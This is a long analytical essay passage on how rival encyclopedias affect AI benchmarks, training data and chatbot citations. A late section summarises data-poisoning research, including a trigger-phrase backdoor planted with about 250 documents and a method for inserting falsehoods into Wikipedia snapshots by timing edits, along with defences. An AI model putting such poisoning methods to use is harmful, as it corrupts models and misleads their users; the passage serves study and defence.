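| Before looking for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous or conflicting questions without numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove questions whose numeric answers differ by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of numbers on the remaining numeric questions | 1,073 | 58.4% |

(The score is the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of those it attempted.)

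The two removal steps removed 145 questions, or 12%, and raised Gemini's score by 2.5 points. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its score is close to its plain accuracy. The figures therefore imply that it had answered only about a third of the removed questions correctly. The true share may be higher, because Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers in the questions they kept. The 145 include vague questions and plain mistakes as well as real conflicts, and the published totals don't separate them.

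This was a reasonable way to clean up a trivia test, but it is a bad way to handle political facts because it removes the questions a developer most needs to ask. It also lets the editors of any encyclopedia remove a fact from the test by denying it. A developer who dropped every fact disputed in Ruwiki, for example, would have to drop Soviet responsibility for the Katyn massacre.

Dropping questions whose sources conflict also depends on noticing the conflict. Google had already removed 809 questions because their sources restricted AI crawlers, which many news publishers do. Haas and colleagues report that established encyclopedias are prominent among the remaining sources, and they take this as a sign of quality. Their prominence probably also means fewer independent sources were left to contradict the encyclopedias.

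Dropping ambiguous items also affects some models more than others. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) cleaned a set of 1,749 items that test whether a program can tell if a document supports a statement. They corrected 117 labels and removed 159 ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's much larger o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous items alone, MiniCheck had scored 30.9 and o1 9.4.

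Seo and colleagues trust the new ranking more, and they may well be right. But they examined an item only if at least one of four large models disagreed with its label, so their method was more likely to find faults that lowered large models' scores than faults that raised them, though they left those four models out of the ranking. Anyone who drops items should publish them, along with the scores from before and after the removal.

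#### Accepting several answers

The developer could instead accept any fact that either work supports. A would then score 88% and B 92%.

Accepting a range of answers works well when sources measure the same thing slightly differently. SimpleQA Verified gives the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,578, but accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. The allowed error is usually about 1% for smaller quantities, and counts up to 50 must be exact. These ranges raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions, presumably because the old grader had marked close answers wrong.

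Accepting an answer if any listed reference work supports it is less effective when one encyclopedia says that an army killed civilians and another says it didn't. A model that always repeats one government's version would get the same mark as a model that always repeats the other's. Each work added to the list can only raise scores, so a developer who accepted enough of them would end up with a test that every model passes. An answer should therefore need some evidence besides its appearance in an encyclopedia to count as correct.

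Under SimpleQA Verified's instructions, a response that names several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. This stops models from earning marks by listing guesses, but it also denies credit to a model that accurately reports a disagreement between sources. For a contested fact, the answer key should also list a description of the disagreement as acceptable.

#### Reporting a score for each source

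FActScore suits this repair because the developer only has to rerun the formula with a different source. A scores 86% against the first work and 70% against the second, while B scores 76% and 88%. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) similarly reports how well AI-written articles cover the facts in the corresponding Wikipedia article and, separately, how often their own references support their statements.

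Two scores show that a model's result depends on the reference work, but they don't produce a winner, and a company will be tempted to advertise the higher one. Printing the Wikipedia and Ruwiki scores side by side could also suggest that the two works are equally reliable, and their methods of correcting errors give no reason to believe that.

A low score may also come from omissions in the reference work. FActScore labels a fact "not supported" both when the source contradicts it and when the source doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and attributed seven to information missing from Wikipedia, such as the actor Kang Ji-hwan's gifts to charity. They assumed that Wikipedia would have mentioned these things if they were true, which seems doubtful for charitable donations. In another of the 30 cases, Wikipedia contradicted itself about how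 many awards the person had won for a film.

*Multi-FAct* (2024) found a similar effect between language editions of Wikipedia. It graded English biographies of 100 people against the English edition and against the edition in each person's regional language, and longer articles were better references. Pooling several non-English editions worked better than using just one. Pooling helps when one edition omits what another includes, but not when they contradict each other.

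A developer who reports a score per source should therefore use three labels, as Saeed and Razniewski did, and count contradictions separately from omissions. If the second encyclopedia omitted most of the 18 facts from A that only the first supports, the gap between A's two scores would have little to do with politics.

#### Regrading from primary evidence

The last repair is to find out which encyclopedia is right. Suppose the first is right about a share t of the contested facts, and that this share is the same for both models. A then scores 68 + 18t + 2(1 − t) = 70 + 16t, and B scores 72 + 4t + 16(1 − t) = 88 − 12t. The scores are equal when t is 18/28, or about 64%, so A should rank higher only if the first encyclopedia is right about more than that share of the contested facts. The developer may not have to settle all 40 to find out whether t is above or below 64%.

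Checking is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators check it against preselected web pages. At that price, regrading all 200 facts in the example would cost $1,500, and regrading only the contested ones would cost $300. Checking facts in court records or archives would cost more.

Their choice of pages also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on Wikipedia. They fixed a list of acceptable websites in advance, mostly from government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. They also included 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia had cited at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections, because Wikipedia's editors had accepted them. An auditor who wanted evidence independent of Wikipedia would have to remove those sites, or at least report the results without them.

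Niwa and colleagues also attach a date to every label, since the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. A date would remove some apparent conflicts between encyclopedias. For example, Grokipedia's account of the SpaceX share sale differed only because it was out of date.

A benchmark's labels should be open to revision, because new evidence can appear after it comes out. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a benchmark of 944 claims from long research reports written by AI systems. When a model's verdict differs from the current label, the model must submit its evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the recorded reasons for the label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The model is then scored against the revised labels.

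Huang and colleagues had good reason to distrust fixed labels. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of auditing the arguments of successively better AI checkers, they reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may come from rechecking the same claims, since apparently no comparison group did so without AI help. The researchers made most of the hidden claims by inserting errors into sentences, so those claims had a definite answer, which some political disputes lack.

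Huang and colleagues also ran their own checker on 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, an older benchmark with fixed labels. The checker's verdicts differed from 36 of the labels, and on inspection 32 of these differences seemed to come from errors in the benchmark. For example, the benchmark had marked as true a claim that the US Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision was seen as a setback for gun rights supporters, although their side had won. Another claim was that Lawson was first established in 1975, which is right for the Japanese company, but the brand began as an American dairy store in 1939.

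The checker was 82% accurate by the original labels. Counting all 32 cases in its favour would raise that to 98%, but Huang and colleagues estimate 93%, perhaps because some of the claims are too vague to have a right answer. The researchers did the inspection themselves and looked only at cases where their checker disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any where the two agreed but were both wrong.

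That gap is serious for contested facts. If the annotators, the checker and the auditor all rely on Wikipedia, none of them is likely to challenge a label that Wikipedia supports. At least one challenger should use a reference work with different politics, and the auditor should decide based on the primary evidence each side produces.

Revision also makes scores from different dates hard to compare, so Huang and colleagues tie each result to a version of the benchmark. They plan to bring the experts back whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, in case the labels are drifting towards the verdicts the AI checkers tend to give. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work, but on the test claims the experts spent about two thirds of their time on the first round of labelling and only a third on the three audits.

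#### Choosing between them

| Repair | Model A | Model B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop contested facts | 85% | 90% | Removes the political questions that most need testing |
| Accept either work's answer | 88% | 92% | Misses a model that always takes one side |
| Report a score for each work | 86% and 70% | 76% and 88% | Gives no single winner |
| Regrade from primary evidence | 68% to 88% | 72% to 92% | Slow and expensive, and some facts stay unsettled |

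A developer should usually start by scoring models against each source separately, which takes little work and shows whether the ranking depends on the contested facts. If the ranking stays the same, the developer may not need to go further. If it changes, the developer should regrade the contested facts using primary evidence. When the evidence supports two answers, the answer key can accept either one, or a description of the disagreement. The developer should drop only the facts for which nobody can find useful evidence, and report how many were dropped.

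### What BorderLines measures

BorderLines is an unusual test because all its questions are about disputes. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built it from 251 disputed territories in English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes as of May 2023. For each territory, they asked models a multiple-choice question, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They asked it in English and in each claimant's main language, which for Ceuta means Spanish and Arabic.

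The answer key for each territory is the country that Wikipedia's list gives as controlling it. The list gives exactly one for 161 territories, and the other 90 have no answer in the key. A basic "concurrence score" is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. Li and colleagues average it in different ways to get three main measures.

- **Agreement with Wikipedia** compares the model's English answer with the key.
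- **Geopolitical bias** compares agreement with the key in two groups of languages. GPT-4 agreed with it 76.9% of the time in the controlling country's language and 63.2% in the other claimants' languages. The difference, 13.7 points, divided by 63.2 gives a bias of about 22%. A model that gives the same answers in every language scores zero.
- **Consistency** compares the model's answers in different languages with one another and doesn't use the key.

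Li and colleagues chose the word "concurrence" over "accuracy" because, they say, the subject has no ground truth. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) reuse the test but call agreement with Wikipedia "factuality", so they report that models often become less factual when they retrieve state media. The earlier wording was better because, as Li, Haider and colleagues themselves note, Wikipedia is only one source.

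The trouble is partly in the question, because what looks like a single fact can contain several. "Crimea is a territory of Russia" makes at least two claims, one about who controls Crimea and one about whose it legally is. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, while most of the world considers it part of Ukraine. Similarly, Israel controls the Golan Heights, which are internationally recognized as Syrian. If the answer key goes by control, a model that answers "Ukraine" on the basis of international law is marked wrong. If it goes by recognition, so is a model that answers "Russia" because Russia governs Crimea.

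When asked in Russian whose territory Crimea is, GPT-4 chose Russia but added a note on the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. The scoring counted only the country chosen. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it chose Ukraine in both languages. Its answers on Crimea were then fully consistent, but whether they were correct depended on what the answer key meant by "territory".

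A high agreement score therefore shows that a model's English answers match Wikipedia's 2023 list of which country controlled each territory, which a model could achieve by memorizing Wikipedia. A low score could reflect a lack of knowledge, since some of the territories are very obscure, or a different definition of ownership. A forced choice between countries can't distinguish the two. The agreement and bias scores also exclude the 90 territories without a single controller, where the disputes may be sharpest.

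Consistency is the more useful measure for political bias, because people who disagree about Crimea can still agree that a model shouldn't change its answer with the user's language. But a model can be consistently wrong, and its consistency can get worse while its other scores improve. The peacekeeper instruction cut GPT-4's geopolitical bias from 21.6% to 10.2%, while its consistency on the 90 territories without a single controller fell from 65.6 to 56.3.

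Most of the ambiguity would disappear if the test asked which government administered Crimea on a given date, and which country most governments recognised it as part of on that date. An encyclopedia that takes Russia's side and one that takes Ukraine's could agree on the first question. Evaluators could settle the second from UN votes and governments' statements, without relying on either encyclopedia.

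## Choosing which reference works to train on

A developer can replace a benchmark's answer key in an afternoon, but changing what a model has learned requires more training, which costs far more, so the choice of training text deserves at least as much checking as the choice of benchmark. Most developers no longer publish what they train on, so the best figures on training data come from old models and a few open ones.

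### How much Wikipedia a model reads

According to *Epistemic Substitution*, the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, included about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, which made up 3% of the weighted training mix. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in all, so the training must have covered Wikipedia about three times. English Wikipedia had a weight of about 1.5% in the Pile, a public collection that many researchers used. Wikipedia in 20 languages made up 4.5% of the training mix for Meta's first LLaMA model.

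Newer open models take much less of their main training text directly from Wikipedia, but they may also train on text derived from it later. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training text. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 2.5 billion of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, or 0.04%. Many developers now add a second stage, called midtraining, which uses a smaller amount of text that they consider especially useful. Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model had written from Wikipedia passages. Olmo 3 was therefore trained on more text derived from Wikipedia than text taken directly from it, and an auditor who looked only at the main stage would miss the derived text.

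In a trial run, those questions and answers raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points. Most of the gain came from three reading tests, two of which (SQuAD and DROP) take their passages from Wikipedia.

The previous version used Wikipedia's own text in midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this text made up between 3.6% and 7.1% of the mix, depending on the size of the run, and that the longest run repeated the same 3.7 billion tokens four times.

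Even these figures leave out web pages that copy or paraphrase Wikipedia, because those are counted as ordinary web pages. A better measure for contested facts is how often the training text states each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, guess that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large web crawl a million times. Wikipedia hardly matters for a fact like that, but it and its copies may be the only sources for a minor politician's birth date. With an open training set, an auditor can take 100 contested facts, search for passages that contain both the subject and the answer, and trace a sample of them to their sources.

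### Wikipedia as a standard for other pages

Wikipedia also influences which other pages a model is trained on. Much of the web is spam, advertising or fragments, so developers score pages automatically and keep the better ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to distinguish a set of good texts (Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to) from unfiltered web pages, then favoured pages that the classifier rated as similar to the good texts.

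*AboutMe* (2024) lists two variants. CCNet ranks pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia can predict their wording. The other, used for LLaMA and the public dataset RedPajama, selects pages that resemble those Wikipedia cites as references. Wikipedia's ratings of news outlets can affect the training text through this second filter, because outlets that editors have deprecated supply few of the good examples. The effect may be small, since the classifier scores a page's wording and a deprecated newspaper can sound much like an approved one.

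A high score on such a filter is not evidence of accuracy. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and applied it to American school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a separate comparison of news sources, the scores had little relationship to factual reliability.

Some developers have since stopped using Wikipedia as the model of a good page. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared classifiers trained on Wikipedia, on a mix like GPT-3's, and on sets of instructions and answers. (For the Wikipedia version, the researchers deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", at least one of which appears in 90% of articles.) Olmo 3's developers trained their classifier on instructions and answers too, and added chatbot conversations. Others ask a language model to rate pages for educational value, then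 train a small classifier to predict the ratings.

That second approach may still favour Wikipedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. They scored both versions with three of these classifiers. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. Between 5% and 7% of the pages scored 2 or less before the rewrite but passed a cut-off of 3 after it.

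Some of that increase may be justified, because a well-organised page is easier to learn from. But when students rated 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap across all the pages is probably smaller, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed the most.

A filter of this kind probably won't keep out a rival encyclopedia, because Grokipedia and Ruwiki use much the same style as Wikipedia and the filter should rate all three highly. The rating can also affect how many times a page appears in the training data. Olmo 3's recipe discards the lowest-scoring web pages and includes the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

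### A training set grown from Wikipedia

SYNTH, an open training set of almost 80 billion tokens, takes the dependence close to its limit. *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company Pleias and several universities, explains how AI models wrote it from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most come from a list of 50,000 "vital" articles that Wikipedia's editors consider the most important, and the researchers added thousands more on law, medicine and chemistry. (The abstract counts 58,698 articles, but the account of the fact check counts 52,183.)

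One model writes about a hundred varied questions for each passage. A second model then answers each question using that passage and a related one, and gives its reasoning. A fifth of the questions are absurd, ambiguous or unanswerable, and the intended response to these is to decline, hedge or correct the question.

Models can learn a lot from a small amount of such text. A SYNTH model with 600 million parameters scored within a point of Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended questions after training on less than 0.5% as many tokens.

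To measure accuracy, the researchers picked 500 of the seed articles and asked each model what it knew about each article's subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the responses into atomic facts, and a grader checked each one against the article. For the 600-million-parameter model, the articles supported 42% of the facts, contradicted 11%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. Precision was 79% when the rest were excluded.

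This is a fair test of whether a model has retained the contents of its textbook, but no check against the text a model learned from can detect errors in that text.

The researchers also tested the models on the subjects of 600 well-regarded Wikipedia articles from outside the seed set. Their largest model declined to answer on 67% of these subjects, compared with 20% of the seed subjects, and its precision fell from 82% to 62%. A model trained on web data that takes similar compute to run declined on only 7% and kept a precision of 81%. The largest model's higher rate of declining is partly encouraging, because a model should decline when it lacks the information to answer.

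SYNTH shows how cheaply a developer can now choose a small model's facts. Someone could run the same process on Grokipedia or Ruwiki and would probably get a model just as faithful to that work. *It's All Training* cites a larger experiment in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a trillion tokens of study material based on Wikipedia, well over a hundred times the length of the English edition.

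### Which version the model learns

When two works in the training text disagree, the first thing to check is how often each version appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to recall a fact correctly if they had seen it more often. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the effect with invented biographies. Models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only about one when they saw it 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. A large model therefore has room for both encyclopedias' versions of a contested fact, and the important question is which one it gives when asked.

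*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) gave models extra training on pairs of competing answers and varied only how often the text linked each answer to a keyword. In all nine runs, the models shifted toward the more frequent answer. The effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so developers can't predict from frequency alone how much a particular model will shift.

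#### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Some errors are easier for a model to learn than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P over all the wrong solutions the error generator could write).

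A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one false rule, it scored 49%, so it picked true answers no more often than false ones. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. When the false rule supplied 60% of the examples, the models picked the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they picked the false answer in 90% of pairs.

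The same thing happened with real text. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made false copies by applying the same swaps throughout, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on both versions didn't favour the true one.

These models are small and started with no knowledge, and in a different set of problems they did favor the truth over one false rule, for reasons Krestnikov can't explain. Krestnikov also withdrew several claims from the paper's first version because they didn't hold up under better controls. Still, the basic contrast is plausible, and it suggests that a consistent slant in a reference work is more dangerous than the same number of scattered mistakes. If Grokipedia gives wrong graduation years for a hundred unrelated people, there is no pattern for a model to learn, but there is one if Ruwiki calls the invasion of Ukraine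 a "military operation" in article after article.

#### Style and reputation

Writing style also affects which source a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model preferred facts from newspaper-style text to facts from social media posts in 61% of comparisons, and correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 60%. It had no preference between newspaper and scientific styles. An encyclopedia's formal tone probably gives it a similar advantage over a blog, but not over another encyclopedia.

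A second experiment attributed the statements to invented newspapers. For one set of facts, most other training texts agreed with the newspapers in group A. The model then tended to favor group A's statements about new facts, even though nothing else in the training text supported either side.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found something similar using random strings as source tags. In the first round of training, statements with one tag always matched the other evidence, and statements with a second tag never did. In the next round, the model absorbed new statements more fully when they had the reliable tag. The effect was small but grew with model size. Oddly, however, on one direct kind of question the model did best with a third tag that it had never seen before.

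These results should worry a developer who plans to train on a rival encyclopedia that copies most of its articles. Because the copied articles agree with the rest of the web, the model could learn to treat the whole encyclopedia as reliable, including the articles the rival's owner has rewritten. Nobody seems to have tested this with real encyclopedias. The experiment would be useful and inexpensive, since small models would be enough.

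### What to do with a rival work

#### Leave it out

Blocking a site is easy, but it doesn't remove pages on other sites that copy or quote it. Developers should also block the site before they remove duplicate pages. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute grouped nearly identical web pages and kept only the most recent page in each group. Its crawls ended before Grokipedia existed, but a developer who applied the same rule to a 2026 crawl might keep Grokipedia's copy of an article and discard Wikipedia's original.

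Excluding a reference work also has a drawback. A model that was not trained on Ruwiki can't explain what Ruwiki's articles say about Katyn, and a user may well want to know.

#### Give it less weight

The effect of lowering a site's weight depends on how many other pages carry the same version. Suppose that 90 passages give Wikipedia's version of a fact and 30 give a rival encyclopedia's, but only 10 of the 30 are on the rival's own site. Halving that site's weight lowers the rival version's share from 25% to 22%, and removing the site lowers it to 18%. For an obscure fact that appears once in each encyclopedia and nowhere else, removing the rival's site lowers the share from 50% to zero. Weighting decides the answer mainly on obscure subjects, which editors also check least.

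#### Keep both and label them

A provenance label is attached to a text to show a model or reader where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple version. For the first 90% of training, the developer puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The last 10% has no labels, so that the finished model also works without them.

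Labels help models learn. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk, and models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. That rose to half when every useful text began with a special tag, although nobody had told the models what the tag meant. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw full web addresses learned as much from 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did from 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no difference there, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores can also help if they are fine-grained enough.

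None of these experiments tested what a model trained on labelled sources does when those sources contradict each other. The junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment was useless rather than false. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in tests on artificial languages, that labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to work out which kind of text it was dealing with, and hurt performance when it wasn't. That is a reason for caution, because people often ask about contested facts in a single short line.

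Source labels may teach a model how Ruwiki and Wikipedia differ without determining which account it gives when a user mentions neither. Before relying on labels, a developer should train a small model on both works and test it with unlabelled questions.

#### Go back to the sources

The last choice is to train on the documents that encyclopedias summarise. Some evidence suggests that this works in technical fields. The SYNTH researchers made a telecommunications model in two versions, one from Wikipedia's articles on the subject and the other from those articles plus the industry's official standards. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers to 50 questions on a 100-point scale. The base model scored 27.8, the Wikipedia version 58.7, and the version with the standards 67.8. The standards contained about 30 times as much text as the Wikipedia articles, so the quantity may explain as much of the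 gain as the type of source.

Some fields have plenty of material. Academic papers supplied 805 billion tokens of Olmo 3's main mix, about 320 times as many as Wikipedia and Wikibooks. But the history of a massacre has no official standard. The primary evidence may be in an undigitised archive, or it may consist of two governments' incompatible statements.

A sensible default for most developers is to leave Grokipedia out of the general training text, since much of it repeats Wikipedia and the rest comes from a model whose errors no outside editor can correct. Ruwiki is more worth keeping, in small, labeled amounts, because it records a position that a model should be able to describe. Developers should use the time saved to collect primary documents on the contested subjects users ask about most. These choices don't correct Wikipedia's own slant, and excluding its rivals makes that slant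 a little harder to notice.

### Whether anyone trains on Grokipedia

As of December 2026, no major developer appears to have said publicly that it trains on Grokipedia. Doing so wouldn't be difficult, since Triedman and Mantzarlis published a complete structured copy of the launch version for researchers, and any general web crawl since October 2025 may have picked up its pages. Musk's own company is the most likely to train on it, but it doesn't disclose Grok's training data. Olmo 3 can't have been trained directly on Grokipedia, since its last crawl ended in June 2025. When a chatbot cites Grokipedia in a live answer, it found the page through a search, so the citation isn't evidence that the model was trained on it.

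Outsiders could test whether a model was trained on Grokipedia by asking about the site's distinctive mistakes, such as the article that merged Adair with a baseball manager. If a model with its search tool off answers that PolitiFact's founder once managed the Chicago White Sox, it was probably trained on that article or something derived from it. The tester would need several dozen such errors, and should put the same questions to a model from before October 2025, in case models make these mistakes without training on Grokipedia.

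### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

On 20 June 2025, Musk announced on X that Grok 3.5, which he considered renaming Grok 4, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. His company would then retrain the model on the result. His reason was that there is "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He also asked users to send in "divisive facts", which he defined as politically incorrect but true (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*).

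Part of Musk's plan is ordinary practice. Training text contains a lot of garbage, and developers already use models to rewrite it, as with SYNTH and the questions and answers in Olmo 3. Krestnikov's results strengthen the case for correction, because if training doesn't filter out a consistent falsehood, someone should remove it beforehand. The plan is unusual because one model would decide what is false across all subjects.

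A little arithmetic shows how good that model would have to be. Let e be the share of statements in the corpus that are false, c the share of those that the model corrects, and f the share of true statements that it wrongly changes. After the rewrite, the share of false statements is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f,

and this is lower than e only if f is less than ec ÷ (1 − e). Suppose that 2% of statements are false and that the model corrects 60% of them. It must then spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the true ones just to break even. The cleaner the corpus already is, the harder this becomes. At an error rate of 0.5%, the limit is 0.3%.

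The rewrite would also replace mistakes that came from millions of people, and mostly contradict one another, with mistakes that come from one model and share its assumptions. According to Krestnikov's results, training is least likely to filter out these shared mistakes. The sources would no longer be independent either. If Grok had corrected ten newspapers' accounts of an event, their agreement would show only that Grok had corrected them consistently.

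The corrections also may not be neutral. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company said the change was unauthorised and reversed it. Ngo reports that when Grok compared the frequency of right-wing and left-wing political violence, Musk called the answer a "major fail" and promised an update. He may sincerely have believed that Grok was wrong, but a rewrite of the corpus under his direction would probably delete such answers as errors.

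Nobody outside the company knows whether it carried out the plan. Grokipedia, which appeared four months later, is the closest thing to a visible result.

#### Model collapse

The usual objection to the plan is model collapse, in which models that train on earlier models' output lose rare content and variety, and eventually produce nonsense. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of small language models, each on text from the one before, and the text got steadily worse. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round, the text degraded much less.

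Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), showed how much depends on whether the new data replace the old. They worked out the simplest case, which is fitting a straight-line relationship to the same amount of new data each round. Call the error from one round E. If each round throws away the earlier data, the error after n rounds is n × E, which grows without limit. If each round adds to the earlier data, the error is at most

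E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

because the data from later rounds make up a smaller and smaller part of the total. However many rounds there are, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

Musk said the rewritten corpus would replace the original, which makes collapse more likely than keeping both. But he proposed rewriting human documents, perhaps only once, and collapse comes from many rounds of models generating text without human sources. The SYNTH models learned entirely from machine-written text and did well, probably because every question came with a human-written passage. Slant is therefore probably a greater danger than collapse. A slanted corpus can be varied, fluent and easy to learn from, and a collapse experiment would not detect the slant. The best protection against both problems is to keep the original text, with its dates and sources, next to the corrected version.

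### Seeding text on purpose

Someone who can't choose a developer's training text can still try to influence it by publishing a lot of pages. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, apparently for very few human readers. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of responses. The chatbots cited the network in 8% of responses, often to debunk it, and mainly when better sources had little on the subject.

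NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts were leading, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Both studies also looked at finished chatbots, many of which could search the web, so neither shows that seeded pages changed what a model learned in training.

In laboratory experiments, Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But the trigger phrase had no other meaning for the planted documents to compete with, whereas a false claim about who controls Crimea has to compete with an enormous number of pages that contradict it.

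When the Allen Institute prepared web pages for Olmo 3, it found that 67% were exact copies of others and 23% of the remainder were near-copies. Removing duplicates weakens the crudest campaigns, because a page posted unchanged on a thousand sites then counts about once. But a campaign can now have a language model reword every copy, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's results suggest that an encyclopedic style would help the copies pass some quality filters.

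Wikipedia itself is a target too. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack on the copies of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes periodically and many developers use. Someone who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can insert a falsehood just beforehand. Editors may remove it within minutes, but it stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could do this to at least 6.5% of articles. A developer can prevent most of it by comparing two copies made some weeks apart and leaving out any passage that appears only in the earlier one or is too new to have had much scrutiny.

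Seeding is most likely to work on subjects that few people write about, such as a local official or a small company, where twenty new pages could outnumber all the others. The developer should check those subjects most closely. If most passages supporting a claim appeared within a few weeks of one another, on sites that cite no evidence, the developer should count them as one source.

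## Choosing which reference works to cite in live answers

A developer who keeps Grokipedia out of a model's training text may still see it in the model's answers, because a chatbot with a search tool reads whatever pages the search finds. Live citations are the easiest part of the system to change, since blocking a website takes minutes and needs no retraining. But they can also change without the developer doing anything, when a search engine adjusts its rankings or somebody publishes a new page.

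### How a chatbot picks its sources

The details differ between products and companies publish little about them, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. The model decides whether to search at all. According to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, most of ChatGPT's free answers to users who hadn't logged in skipped the search, so they came from parametric knowledge.
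2. If it searches, it usually rewrites the question as several shorter queries.
3. A search engine ranks pages for each query. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, says that assistants such as ChatGPT use indexes like Google's and Bing's.
4. The system fetches some of the pages and gives their text to the model. Pages behind a paywall, or on sites that block AI crawlers, tend to drop out here.
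5. The model writes an answer from what it has read.
6. It adds links to some of the pages. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (2026) found that ChatGPT retrieves dozens of pages for a single query and cites only about half of them.

A rival encyclopedia can appear in a live answer when a search engine ranks one of its pages highly enough for the system to fetch it, though not necessarily for the user's own words. In a test of 15,000 prompts, Ahrefs' *Only 12% of AI Cited URLs Rank in Google’s Top 10* (2025) found that on average 12% of the links cited by ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were among Google's first ten results for the same prompt. For Perplexity, the figure was nearly a third. The rewritten queries probably explain part of the gap, since each one returns its own list of pages.

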